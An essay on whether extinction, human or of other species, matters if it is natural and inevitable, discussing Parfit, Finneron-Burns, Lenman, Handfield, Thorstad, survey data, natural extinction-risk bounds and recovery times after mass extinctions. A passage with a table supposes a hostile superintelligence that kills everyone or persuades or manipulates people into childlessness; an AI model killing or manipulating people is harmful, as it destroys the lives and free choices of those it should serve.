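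Feinberg argues that people owe it to future humans to protect species. Someone can accept this argument even if they think species have no value of their own. Wienhues and colleagues note that it is uncertain which species future humans will need or value, which is a reason to keep more species than people need today.

Faria's position also gives no support to premise 3. She holds that an extinction is bad only if it is bad for some sentient individual, and that its cause makes no difference. She accepts that this commits her to some kind of stewardship over nature to relieve wild animals' natural suffering. An advocate who uses her case against the value of species therefore needs another basis for the claim that natural harms need no prevention.

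In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns observes that philosophers who discuss humanity's extinction use the word "humanity" in many ways, with no clear agreement. If it means only the biological species, its end might not be bad in itself. Suppose *Homo sapiens* evolved into another species over a million years, as *Homo erectus* may have done, with no early deaths and no break in culture. It would be difficult to say what was bad about that. But a pandemic or a war that ended the species would also kill billions of people and prevent later generations from existing.

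### Parfit's comparison

The British moral philosopher Derek Parfit posed the best-known version of the question of the lost future near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, or between that war and the one that kills everyone. He thought the second difference was very much greater, though he expected most people to choose the first.

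A war that killed 99 per cent of today's roughly 8.2 billion people would cause about 8.1 billion deaths, and killing everyone would add another 82 million. Measured in deaths, the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war is therefore 99 times the difference between that war and extinction. Parfit thought the second difference mattered more because the survivors of the 99 per cent war might rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so nearly all of human history could still lie ahead.

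The 99 per cent war would still be worse than any event in recorded history. He claimed only that extinction would be worse by an even larger amount. His answer also depends on the 82 million survivors being able to rebuild. If they never could, the 99 per cent war would destroy almost as much of the future as extinction would.

Carl Sagan had estimated the size of this loss a year earlier, in an essay on nuclear war. He assumed a constant population, lives of 100 years, and a span of ten million years, which he took as the typical lifetime of a successful species. This gave about 500 trillion future people. A more cautious calculation, with today's population and a span of one million years, gives about 80 trillion, or 10,000 future people for each person now alive.

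These estimates rest on the same fossil durations as the natural-history argument. The durations show that species normally go extinct, but they also suggest that a 300,000-year-old species could have a very long future. They can't be used to predict how long people will actually last, since no earlier species had nuclear weapons. But if an advocate of the argument treats humans as a typical species, they should also accept that a catastrophe this century would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Whether that loss matters less because the species would eventually end anyway depends on how much the timing of extinction matters.

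### Three views of human extinction

Parfit's answer assumes that the absence of future people is a loss, which many philosophers deny. Equivalence views hold that human extinction is bad or wrong only to the extent that the way it comes about is bad or wrong. Finneron-Burns defends such a view in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, mean the loss of rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma.

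She assesses them using contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. On this theory, the pain, the deaths and the traumas count because they give particular people grounds for objecting. A person who never exists cannot object, and the loss of civilisation does not in itself wrong anyone. Extinction would therefore not be wrong on this theory if it happened because people freely chose not to have children and nobody suffered as a result.

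Some critics reply that contractualism does not by itself rule out the claims of possible people. They suggest that if coming into existence can be good for someone, that person might have a claim to exist. It is hard to see who would hold the claim if the person never existed, but the critics are right that ruling it out takes a separate assumption about harm, which contractualism does not settle.

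On a further-loss view, extinction is bad both for the deaths and for what is lost beyond them. Parfit held this view, as does Toby Ord (*The Precipice*, 2020). One version counts the happiness of all the people who would have lived. Henry Sidgwick thought that, on utilitarian principles, it would be the greatest conceivable crime if everyone refused to have children, even though each refusal might be harmless on its own. This version assumes, controversially, that adding happy people makes the world better.

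Other versions of the further-loss view do not rely on that assumption. Ord suggests that humans may be the only beings in the universe who can act on moral reasons. Samuel Scheffler has argued that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last, so a person who values music has a reason to regret its disappearance even if nobody would be left to miss it. A further loss of this kind need not be thousands of times as bad as the deaths. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, some critics worry that concern for humanity as a whole, or for hypothetical future lives, can draw attention away from catastrophes already harming marginalised and Indigenous peoples. Others fear that people could use such high stakes to justify pre-emptive war or authoritarian rule. These are reasons for caution about policies based on a further-loss view, but they do not show that the view is false.

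Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity ceased to exist. The South African philosopher David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. A person who is never born therefore avoids the pains of life and misses nothing. Critics find it arbitrary to treat pain and pleasure so differently. Benatar thinks people should die out by having no children, and he rejects killing.

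The practical differences between the three views depend largely on how extinction happens. Suppose people build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than they are at practically every intellectual task, and its goals conflict with human interests. It might kill everyone violently or without warning, or it might persuade them to stop having children. Assume the AI has no moral value of its own, since an AI successor with moral value would raise further questions.

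| What the superintelligence does | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinctionist view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone violently | Very bad, because of the suffering and the early deaths | Very bad for the same reasons, and worse because of the lost future | The killing is very bad, but a world without people is better |
| Kills everyone instantly and painlessly | Very bad, if death harms the person who dies | Very bad, whether or not death harms the person who dies | The killing is usually wrong, but a world without people is better |
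| Persuades everyone by honest argument to have no children | Not bad, if nobody suffers | Very bad, because of the lost future | Good, or at least better than continuing |

The condition about painless death concerns a dispute that goes back to Epicurus, who held that death cannot harm people because they no longer exist once they are dead. An equivalence theorist who agreed with him would have to say that painlessly killing eight billion people was not bad for any of them, which most readers will take as evidence that Epicurus was wrong. The case of persuasion also requires honest arguments. If the AI deceived or manipulated people, they would not have chosen freely, and an equivalence theorist could object to how extinction came about.

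Nearly all holders of the three views would condemn a superintelligence that killed everyone. Almost no pro-extinctionists favour mass murder, although the Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe environmental group, has called for it. People can therefore agree that such a catastrophe must be prevented even if they disagree about the value of future generations.

On the equivalence view, humanity's absence is not a loss in itself. This may appeal to advocates of the natural-history argument, but it rests on a claim about who can be harmed, and fossils are no evidence for that claim. On the same view, a violent extinction is still as bad as the deaths and suffering it involves. Extinction would be permissible only if it happened harmlessly, such as through voluntary childlessness, and not through a war, an engineered plague or a hostile AI.

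The further-loss view is a harder problem for the advocate, because earlier extinctions are a poor precedent for the loss it describes. No known extinction ended a science or a written literature, and none cut off a culture, except perhaps those of the Neanderthals and other early humans. A person can think that the future loses very little when a beetle species disappears but would lose a great deal if people did. The advocate could reject this only by arguing that culture, science and literature have no value, or that something else would take their place.

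### How the public answers Parfit's question

Stefan Schubert, then a researcher at Oxford, noted that people often cited Parfit's prediction about public opinion but nobody had tested it. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested it in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), first with 1,251 people in Britain and then with 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" and the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll of the smaller catastrophe from 99 per cent of people to 80 per cent, to make recovery more plausible.

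The lower figure probably made Parfit's answer more attractive, because it improved the survivors' prospects and left more people for the larger catastrophe to kill. Even so, only 23 per cent of the British participants thought that the difference between 80 and 100 per cent was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80 per cent. The researchers asked this only of the 83 per cent of this group who had ranked the three outcomes in the order Parfit expected. Other participants answered altered versions of the question. The table gives the share of each group who agreed with Parfit that the last step is greater.

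| Version of the catastrophe | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Kills zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Kills people, with a reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Kills people, but any survivors' descendants enjoy a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was therefore right that most people would disagree with him. Schubert and colleagues think this is partly because people focus on the victims, and they designed the zebra and sterility versions to weaken that focus. The zebra result also bears on the dispute about species, because it suggests that many people see a loss in the end of a species beyond the deaths of its members. If only individual deaths mattered, killing the first 80 per cent of zebras would be four times as bad as killing the rest,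 yet 44 per cent of the British participants thought that the final fifth made the greater difference. They may, however, have been thinking of future zebras or of effects on other wildlife. The sterility result is weaker evidence, because the increase in the American sample was small enough to be due to chance.

The reminder raised the share who agreed with Parfit, which suggests that many people overlook the future unless someone mentions it. But it explicitly told participants to consider long-term consequences, and some may have guessed the answer the researchers wanted. The utopia version is more informative because it changed what was at stake. A large majority then thought extinction uniquely bad, as one would expect if people care how good the lost future would have been. Roughly a quarter to a third still thought that losing the first 80 per cent made the greater difference.

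Schubert and colleagues also asked the original question of people who considered reducing the risk of human extinction the most important cause. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 agreed with Parfit. The group was small and recruited through a newsletter and social media, but its answers differed greatly from the public's. This difference may help explain why specialists and the public disagree about priorities even when both want to prevent extinction.

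The same researchers ran the American and Oxford replications, and no independent team appears to have repeated the comparison. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked whether human extinction within the next century would be good, bad or neither, in two surveys of Americans (185 and 251 people) and one in China (143 people). In each survey, 66 to 70 per cent said bad, 7 to 9 per cent said good, and the rest said neither. An earlier survey of 183 Americans by Schubert's team found that 78 per cent called extinction bad, but it offered only "bad" and "not bad" as answers, which may explain the difference.

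When Coleman and colleagues gave people a list of reasons why extinction would be bad, the most popular were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. So people do recognise further losses when shown a list of them. They also thought extinction was worse if it was painful but, on average, still bad if it was painless, which is hard to reconcile with a strict equivalence view.

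Despite these judgments, preventing extinction came sixth on average among eight social issues in the survey of 251 Americans, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. The median participant in the smaller American survey put the chance of extinction in the next hundred years at 5 per cent, but thought preventing it should become society's highest priority only if the chance reached 30 per cent.

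## Whether prevention is pointless if every species dies out

Nobody can prevent human extinction forever. The Sun will make the Earth too hot to live on long before it swells and engulfs the planet in about five billion years, and people who had moved to other solar systems would eventually run out of usable energy. An advocate of the natural-history argument can therefore accept that the end of humanity would be a great loss but reply that prevention only delays it. That reply relies on premise 4, that every species ends anyway, and it works only if a delay is worth little.

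### Lenman on the date of extinction

The philosopher James Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argued that from an impersonal standpoint it does not matter when humanity disappears. Whenever that happens, there will be a last generation, and nobody will be able to continue the work its members care about. He compared their loss to that of people who planned to have children and discover that they cannot. The last generation's loss is a real misfortune, on his view, but some generation has to suffer it. Toby Handfield, in *A good exit*, quotes Lenman's conclusion that the timing of such evils "makes no very obvious difference", "given that they will happen sometime".

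Lenman also rejected the idea that humanity would die young if it went extinct soon. A person who dies at twenty misses stages of life that most people go through, but he denied that human history has such stages. Whether the present is the childhood or the old age of the species depends on how long people survive. History would need a goal to be cut short in the way a life can be, and he thought few people still believe it has one.

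Lenman thought people still have reason to care about human extinction. In his view, they reasonably want successors who will remember them and value their work, much as they want children. This concern comes from their particular place in history, and it is outweighed if the successors would suffer badly. His argument therefore rejects only an impartial observer's reason for preventing human extinction, and people alive today still have good reasons to prevent it.

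The argument also concerns only when extinction happens, not how. Humanity will certainly die out, but not necessarily through war or plague. It might dwindle peacefully or evolve into another species. Preventing a nuclear war may therefore avert billions of violent deaths altogether, rather than merely postpone them.

### Why people postpone certain deaths

Removing an inflamed appendix from a thirty-year-old is worthwhile even though it only postpones death, perhaps by fifty years. Handfield, a philosopher at Monash University, explains that death harms people when it deprives them of further life that would have been good on balance, so the right comparison is with dying later, not with living for ever. Likewise, the alternative to extinction now is extinction later. Because both histories end in extinction, its inevitability cannot make one better than the other. The comparison depends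 on what would have happened between the earlier date and the later one.

The analogy has a weak point, which helps Lenman. The patient lives through the extra fifty years, whereas most of the people who would live in humanity's extra centuries will never exist if humanity ends now. An equivalence theorist can therefore approve of the operation without valuing the later centuries in themselves. But a catastrophe would also kill people who are alive when it strikes, and they are in the same position as the patient.

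Handfield adds a reply that does not depend on the value of possible people. Postponing extinction benefits the generation that would otherwise have been the last, because others can continue its projects. It makes nobody worse off, since the people who become the last generation would otherwise not have existed. So even though some generation must be the last, there is always a reason of this kind to postpone extinction and never one against it. He points out that this reasoning does not account for how badly the additional generations might suffer.

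Like Lenman, Handfield sees no reason to prefer a longer history to a shorter one if both contain the same number of equally good lives. He compares a population the size of New York that lasts a short time with one the size of Swindon, an English town, that lasts much longer. That seems right, but the example holds the number of lives constant, whereas a catastrophe would prevent most of the lives that would otherwise have been lived.

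He also expects that extinction will eventually be better than survival, because the ageing Sun or the cooling universe will leave only wretched lives. He thinks the last people would face a tragic choice, since they might still want descendants to continue their work. He does not extend this view to nearer dangers such as nuclear war or climate change, because even after a very severe catastrophe, later generations would have some chance of flourishing.

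There are other reasons to value the time before extinction. Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts the view that people should maximise the number of happy lives with the view that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake. On the second view, sustaining humanity is the appropriate response to its value, just as restoring a fresco can be appropriate even though the wall will one day crumble. Owen Clifton, in an abstract on a Queen's University page, notes an objection to counting happiness alone: a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, yet failing to reach the dystopia would not seem a terrible loss. The value of delaying extinction may therefore depend on the kind of future the delay makes possible.

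A more sweeping version of premise 4 holds that nothing matters if everything ends. Samuel Scheffler, quoted in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, thinks humanity's survival matters to people more than they tend to suppose. If he is right, that is a reason to postpone extinction, unless people's efforts have value only if humanity lasts forever. Trisel (2004), in *Human extinction and the value of our efforts*, argues that the significance of these efforts does not depend on how long humanity lasts. A nurse who relieves a patient's pain tonight has done something worthwhile whether humanity lasts another century or another billion years.

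The same points apply to other species. An essay from IAI, a British philosophy organisation, says that "while extinction of a species is inevitable, its timing is not." If the background rate for toads is similar to that for mammals, 2 extinctions per million species-years, Pyron's stubfoot toad could be expected to last about half a million years without human interference. Premise 4 is stronger for a lineage already close to dying out naturally.

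### A limit on the natural risk

How much time humanity could gain by preventing human-caused catastrophes depends on how soon natural causes would wipe it out. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used humanity's survival so far to estimate an upper limit on the rate of extinction from natural causes. Their method doesn't depend on listing specific dangers such as asteroids, volcanoes and diseases, so it also covers natural dangers that nobody has thought of.

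Suppose a species has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its probability of going extinct in any given year, if it has survived until then, is always *m*. Its chance of surviving one year is 1 − *m*, and its chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *m*)^*T*. When *m* is small, this is very close to e^(−*mT*), where e is about 2.718.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At an annual risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 10 per cent. An older fossil from Morocco and the record of the whole genus *Homo* give even lower upper limits on the risk.

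| Record of survival | Annual risk | Chance of surviving that long |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | less than 1 in a million |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | about 10% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | about 10% |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | about 10% |

Each 10 per cent figure is the annual risk at which surviving for the period in that row would have had a one-in-ten chance. Outcomes that unlikely happen fairly often, and the figure does not mean that the true risk has a 90 per cent probability of being lower. The last row also needs caution, because a genus can survive while some of its species die out, as several human species did. One high estimate for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, equals an annual risk of about 1 in 560,000, which is higher than the 1 in 870,000 in the last row.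 So 1 in 870,000 is a plausible figure for the natural risk to humanity, but not a proven maximum.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

An obvious objection to this method is that anyone who can study the record will find that their ancestors survived, whether the risk was low or high. A long record of survival might therefore show only that the people studying it were lucky.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answered with models of how long a species takes to develop the science needed to study its own past. In the simplest model, this happens by chance at a constant rate. Suppose that humans typically died out within 1,000 years, while science typically took a million years to develop. Nearly all such species would die out without developing it. The rare exceptions would develop it after about 1,000 years on average, so they would find a record of their own past about that long.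 The record people have found is at least 200 times as long, which is strong evidence against so high a risk. However slowly science develops in this model, the correction raises the limits by less than a factor of two. The limit at the 10 per cent level, for example, rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

This answer fails if no species could develop science in less than 195,000 years, because every species that did so would find a long record of survival, and the record's length would be almost no evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. At an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years would be below 1 in 200 million, and they doubt that an unusually early start to science could be less likely than that. Signs of modern behaviour, such as art and advanced tools, appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years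 ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This gap suggests that the timing depended partly on circumstances.

Other evidence also suggests that the natural risk of human extinction is low. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000, so long survival is not unique to the one species that does science. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million, even when smaller events are counted along with the five largest. By one estimate, volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres occur every 17,000 years, which would mean about a dozen since *Homo sapiens* appeared. Most great apes seem to have avoided a population collapse after the largest eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago, and human communities in southern Africa thrived before and after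 it. This evidence doesn't prove that the risk is tiny, but a hidden high risk would probably have left more traces.

### What a human-caused risk adds

If the annual risk of extinction is constant, a species' expected remaining survival time is one divided by that risk, so a natural risk of 1 in 870,000 per year gives humanity an expected 870,000 more years. At the same constant risk, the expected remaining time is the same for a species that has already lasted 300,000 years as for a new one.

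If people add a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the total is only slightly more than 1 in 1,000, and expected survival falls from about 870,000 years to about 999. If the natural risk had been 1 in 1,000, the same addition would have cut expected survival from 1,000 years to 500. A human-caused risk therefore removes more expected years when the natural risk is low.

The calculation assumes that both risks stay constant for ever. This is a fair approximation for natural risks, because palaeontologists have found that constant rates describe the survival of many groups reasonably well. The assumption is much less certain for risks that people create. If the extra risk of 1 in 1,000 lasted for only a century, humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving it, and expected survival would fall only to about 787,000 years. That would still be a loss of more than 80,000 years, about 800 times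 the length of the dangerous century.

There is no long record from which to measure the human-caused risks. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins collect the available estimates, which include measured frequencies and personal judgments.

| Threat | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid more than 1 km across | 1 in 120,000 chance of an impact in the coming century |
| Vast lava flows linked to past mass extinctions | One every 20 to 30 million years |
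| Supernova or gamma-ray burst near the Earth | One every 250 to 500 million years |
| Engineered pathogen | "Extremely low" risk of extinction, or 1 in 30 this century |
| Advanced AI | 38 to 51% of 2,778 AI researchers gave extinction, or something equally bad, at least a 10% chance |

Not all of the natural events would be fatal to humanity, so their frequencies overstate the risk of extinction. The figure of 1 in 30 for engineered pathogens is Toby Ord's own judgment, and the survey result varied with the wording of the question. Still, an annual natural risk of 1 in 870,000 comes to about 1 in 8,700 per century. Even if Ord's figure were a hundred times too high, engineered pathogens alone would pose a greater risk than all natural causes together.

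The risk of extinction from nuclear war is harder to compare with the natural risk. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the natural risk. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, 1962 was an exceptional year, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. It would still leave the survivors less able to deal with other threats.

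Natural and human causes can also combine. The risk researcher Seth Baum, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, warns that the figure of 1 in 870,000 leaves out how natural threats might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. A disease that would once have remained local can now spread by air travel, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this but point out that, for a natural disease to pose an annual extinction risk of 1 in 1,000, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14 and perhaps by 870. Most of the danger would then come from those conditions, which people may be able to change.

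### Thorstad's case that high risk makes prevention less valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad has given a more serious reason for thinking that delay is worth little, and it does not depend on cosmology or on doubts about the value of future people. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human life has the same value *v*, and in each century humanity has the same probability *r* of dying out. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

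*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent per century, the future is worth four centuries of human life, but if the risk is 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999 centuries.

Suppose that people cut the risk in this century alone by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*. Their chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. If they survive, they gain this century, worth *v*, and a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, for a total of *v*/*r*. The cut is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

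The risk *r* cancels out, so halving a risk of 20 per cent and halving a risk of 2 per cent are both worth half a century of human life. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter. A cut of one percentage point is worth less at high risk than at low risk, 0.05*v* when the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5*v* when it is 2 per cent. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only *v*.

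*High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, considers more generous assumptions. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth this century is worth 0.5*v* instead of 0.1*v*. If every century has the same value but people can cut the risk by a tenth in all of them, the cut is still worth only about 0.56*v*. The value rises much more if the risk later falls. If two centuries at 20 per cent are followed by a permanent risk of 0.1 per cent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16*v*. With ten dangerous centuries it is worth 2.8*v*, and with fifty only 0.1*v*. Similarly, someone who faces a 20 per cent daily chance of dying only this weekend has good reason to take care, but someone who faces it every day for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do this weekend.

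Natural extinction contributes almost nothing to this result, though an advocate of premise 4 might welcome it. Suppose that people face a 20 per cent risk this century and afterwards only the natural risk of 1 in 8,700 per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. Surviving this century is then worth about 8,700*v*, so the cut is worth about 174*v*, over 1,700 times as much as when the 20 per cent risk continues for ever. Delay is worth little in Thorstad's model only because people are expected to go on endangering themselves.

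The argument therefore depends on whether the danger will pass. Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would grow wise enough to control its technology, but Thorstad finds little detail in this hope and little reason to expect the enormous fall in risk that it requires. He takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In this model, societies spend more on safety as they become richer, because further consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas those who fear extinction mostly fear new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend their money in the best way, but they usually underfund protection that benefits the whole world. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period.

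His doubts are reasonable, but they do not justify certainty. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think humanity is either very likely or very unlikely to survive for a billion years. Even a small chance of long survival matters because a long future would be worth so much more than a short one. Someone who sees only a one in ten chance that the risk will fall to the natural level after this century should value the cut at about 17*v*, even if the 20 per cent risk continues in all other cases. The estimate depends heavily on that one in ten chance, for which nobody has good data.

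Thorstad's conclusion is also narrower than premise 4 requires. He denies that reducing the risk is so astronomically valuable that even a minute reduction would outweigh relieving poverty, but he does not deny that it is valuable. A century of human life is an enormous good, and cutting the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point saves 82 million of today's 8.2 billion people in expectation, however dangerous later centuries may be.

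### Whether fear of extinction weakens the will to prevent it

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a related result about incentives. Economists discount future benefits, giving them less weight the later they arrive, partly because the person meant to enjoy them may be dead by then. Growiec and Prettner ask whether the risk that everyone will die has the same effect as the risk that one person will.

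In their model, humanity faces a constant extinction risk *m* in each period and, if it survives, each person has a constant risk *d* of dying, whatever their age. There are no other reasons for impatience. Selfish people multiply the weight of a benefit by (1 − *m*)(1 − *d*) for each period they have to wait, so the two risks affect them in the same way. People who care equally about their descendants also take account of the birth rate *b*, so their factor is (1 − *m*)(1 − *d*)(1 + *b*). When births exactly replace deaths, the last two terms cancel, leaving 1 − *m*, because children can enjoy what their dead parents would have enjoyed, but nobody can if humanity dies out.

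With a constant population and an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a benefit 50 years away keeps 95 per cent of its weight. At 1 per cent a year, it keeps about 61 per cent. Growiec and Prettner infer that people who come to believe the risk is higher will become more impatient, and so less willing to pay for projects that reduce it. Less prevention would raise the risk further. They allow, however, that people may still support a measure if they believe it will lower the risk.

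That exception covers much of what prevention is supposed to do. In the model, *m* is fixed and nobody can pay to reduce it, so the claim about prevention is inferred from the discount rates rather than derived from the model. The inference is most plausible for slow projects, such as research that might make people safer in fifty years. It is weaker for a measure that lowers the risk next year, because the benefit arrives too soon to be discounted much.

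The effect may also be small. Growiec and Prettner cite discount rates of about 5 per cent a year in models of whole economies, and an average of about 33 per cent in experiments with individuals. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, at one in six by 2100. Spread over a century, that is roughly 0.2 per cent a year, so accepting his estimate would add little to people's existing impatience. Growiec and Prettner did not test whether learning about extinction risk makes people less willing to prevent it.

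Even a large effect would explain the neglect of these dangers but would not justify it. It makes sense to give less weight to a benefit that may never arrive. But if a government is creating the dangers that make the future unlikely, it cannot reasonably cite that unlikelihood as a reason to leave them in place. Growiec and Prettner themselves recommend binding carbon prices, international coordination on AI safety and enforced treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

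## Whether recovery and new species make up for an extinction

Preventing an extinction would matter less if something just as good soon replaced what died out. The natural-history argument relies on this idea in Premise 5, that life recovers and new forms follow. The premise is biologically true, since diversity has returned after every mass extinction so far. But the argument works only if the recovery also makes up for the loss, which depends on how long it takes, what comes back and who benefits.

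### Gould on the planet's timescale and ours

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accepted more of premise 5 than most conservationists do and still rejected the conclusion. His essay *The Golden Rule* (1990), which the blogger bending_sickle quotes at length, is about the red squirrels of Mount Graham in Arizona, where astronomers wanted to build an observatory. Apologists for development had cited palaeontologists to argue that losing such animals was a comfortable part of an inevitable order.

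Gould agreed that extinction is the normal fate of species and that life regains or surpasses its former diversity within several million years of a mass extinction. He also dismissed the idea that people are stewards of a fragile planet. By his figures, all the world's nuclear weapons had one ten-thousandth of the power of the asteroid that may have ended the Cretaceous, and even under the most radical forecasts of global warming, the Earth would be cooler than it had often been before humans.

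Quoting only the part of Gould's essay about recovery reverses its conclusion. Gould warned that people often misread this point as permission to stop worrying about environmental damage. He concluded that millions of years are the wrong scale for human decisions. The planet would recover from a nuclear war, but people would be "killed and maimed by the billions" and their cultures would perish. The planet would also prosper without polar ice, but most major cities would flood because they were built as ports. He asked what a recovery ten million years from now could mean to a species unlikely to last that long. He thought letting the squirrels go extinct because all species die made no more sense than leaving a child's curable infection untreated because all humans are mortal.

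He proposed that people follow the golden rule and treat the planet as they would wish it to treat them. He thought people needed this pact, although the planet did not. He argued for saving species, but thought that people should decide case by case whether to save local populations and subspecies, which constantly change and interbreed.

Gould's argument is very strong where people are harmed. It is weaker for a species that nobody needs, because a late recovery matters only if the loss is bad for someone in the meantime. A person who cares only about the variety of life in the very long run could argue that the geological scale is the right one, but they would have to care nothing about any creature that lives during the next several million years. Pyron did not hold that view, since he wanted to protect future people.

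### How long recovery takes

Marine life took 5 to 10 million years to recover from the end-Permian extinction, by most estimates. On land, peat-forming plants vanished so completely that no known coal dates from roughly the first 10 million years afterwards. Fossils from Colorado suggest that mammals regained their former size within about 100,000 years of the end-Cretaceous extinction, but the number of ocean plankton species took some 10 million years to return to its earlier level.

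*Mammal diversity will take millions of years to recover* (Davis, Faurby and Svenning, 2018) estimates how long mammals would take to recover from the losses that people are causing. It measures diversity as the amount of separate evolutionary history in a group. Each branch on the mammal family tree represents a span of time, and the sum of all the branches is the group's phylogenetic diversity. The pygmy sloth of Panama split from its closest relative only 8,900 years ago, so its extinction would remove 8,900 years from the total. The aardvark is the last member of its order, and its extinction would remove more than 75 million years.

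Their calculation began with 30 versions of the tree, each including the mammals that had died out over the past 130,000 years. They turned each living species' threat category into a probability of extinction and removed species accordingly. They then let the surviving lineages split and die out until the total length of the branches had returned to its old value. The rates for this step, estimated from fossils, were 0.276 new species and 0.272 extinctions per million species-years.

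Mammals have lost more than 300 species and 2.5 billion years of evolutionary history over the past 130,000 years. If conservation carries on as it is for 50 years and extinctions then fall to the natural rate, restoring all the lost history would take 5 to 7 million years. Restoring only what mammals are likely to lose in those 50 years would take 3 to 5 million. A much faster recovery is hard to imagine, because to finish within 500,000 years, mammals would have to split into new species so quickly that the world would hold over 22,000 of them, including about 6,000 species of rats and their relatives.

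The measure can also make a loss look trivial. Each surviving species adds a year of evolutionary history every year, so the 5,418 other mammal species would make up for the loss of the pygmy sloth in 1.64 years, even though no new sloth would have evolved by then. Davis and colleagues recognised this problem and looked at body size as well. Because the largest mammals died out first, the median mammal now weighs 14 per cent less than it did before human-linked extinctions. Even if all extinctions stopped today, it would take 4 to 5 million years to regain its former weight.

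These estimates assume that extinctions will soon fall to the natural rate, which is optimistic. But recovery could also be faster than estimated, because some groups have formed new species unusually fast after mass extinctions. Davis and colleagues doubt that mammals do so, and note that the largest land mammals took over 10 million years to evolve from the size of a horse to the size of an elephant.

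Recovery can take longer still where few newcomers arrive. *The macroevolutionary impact of recent and imminent mammal extinctions on Madagascar* traces the island's 250 or so original species of land mammal to 33 colonisations, 28 by bats and only five by mammals that cannot fly. The mammals that cannot fly would take 2.9 million years to regain the diversity they had before people arrived, or 23 million if the species now under threat die out.

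| What recovers | Estimated time | Multiple of the age of *Homo sapiens* |
|---|---|---|
| Marine life after the end-Permian extinction | 5–10 million years | 17–33 |
| Ocean plankton after the end-Cretaceous extinction | about 10 million years | about 33 |
| Mammal history likely to be lost in 50 years | 3–5 million years | 10–17 |
| The same, plus losses of the past 130,000 years | 5–7 million years | 17–23 |
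| Madagascar's non-flying mammals, if threatened species die out | 23 million years | 77 |

Even a complete recovery does not make up for the species missing in the meantime. Suppose an extinction halves the number of species, which then climbs steadily back over ten million years. On average, a quarter of the species are missing during the recovery, a total shortfall equal to having no species at all for 2.5 million years. Later life could offset this only by becoming more diverse than it would have been without the extinction. Gould acknowledged that life sometimes surpasses its old diversity, but nobody can know in advance that it will.

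### New species in a world that people have changed

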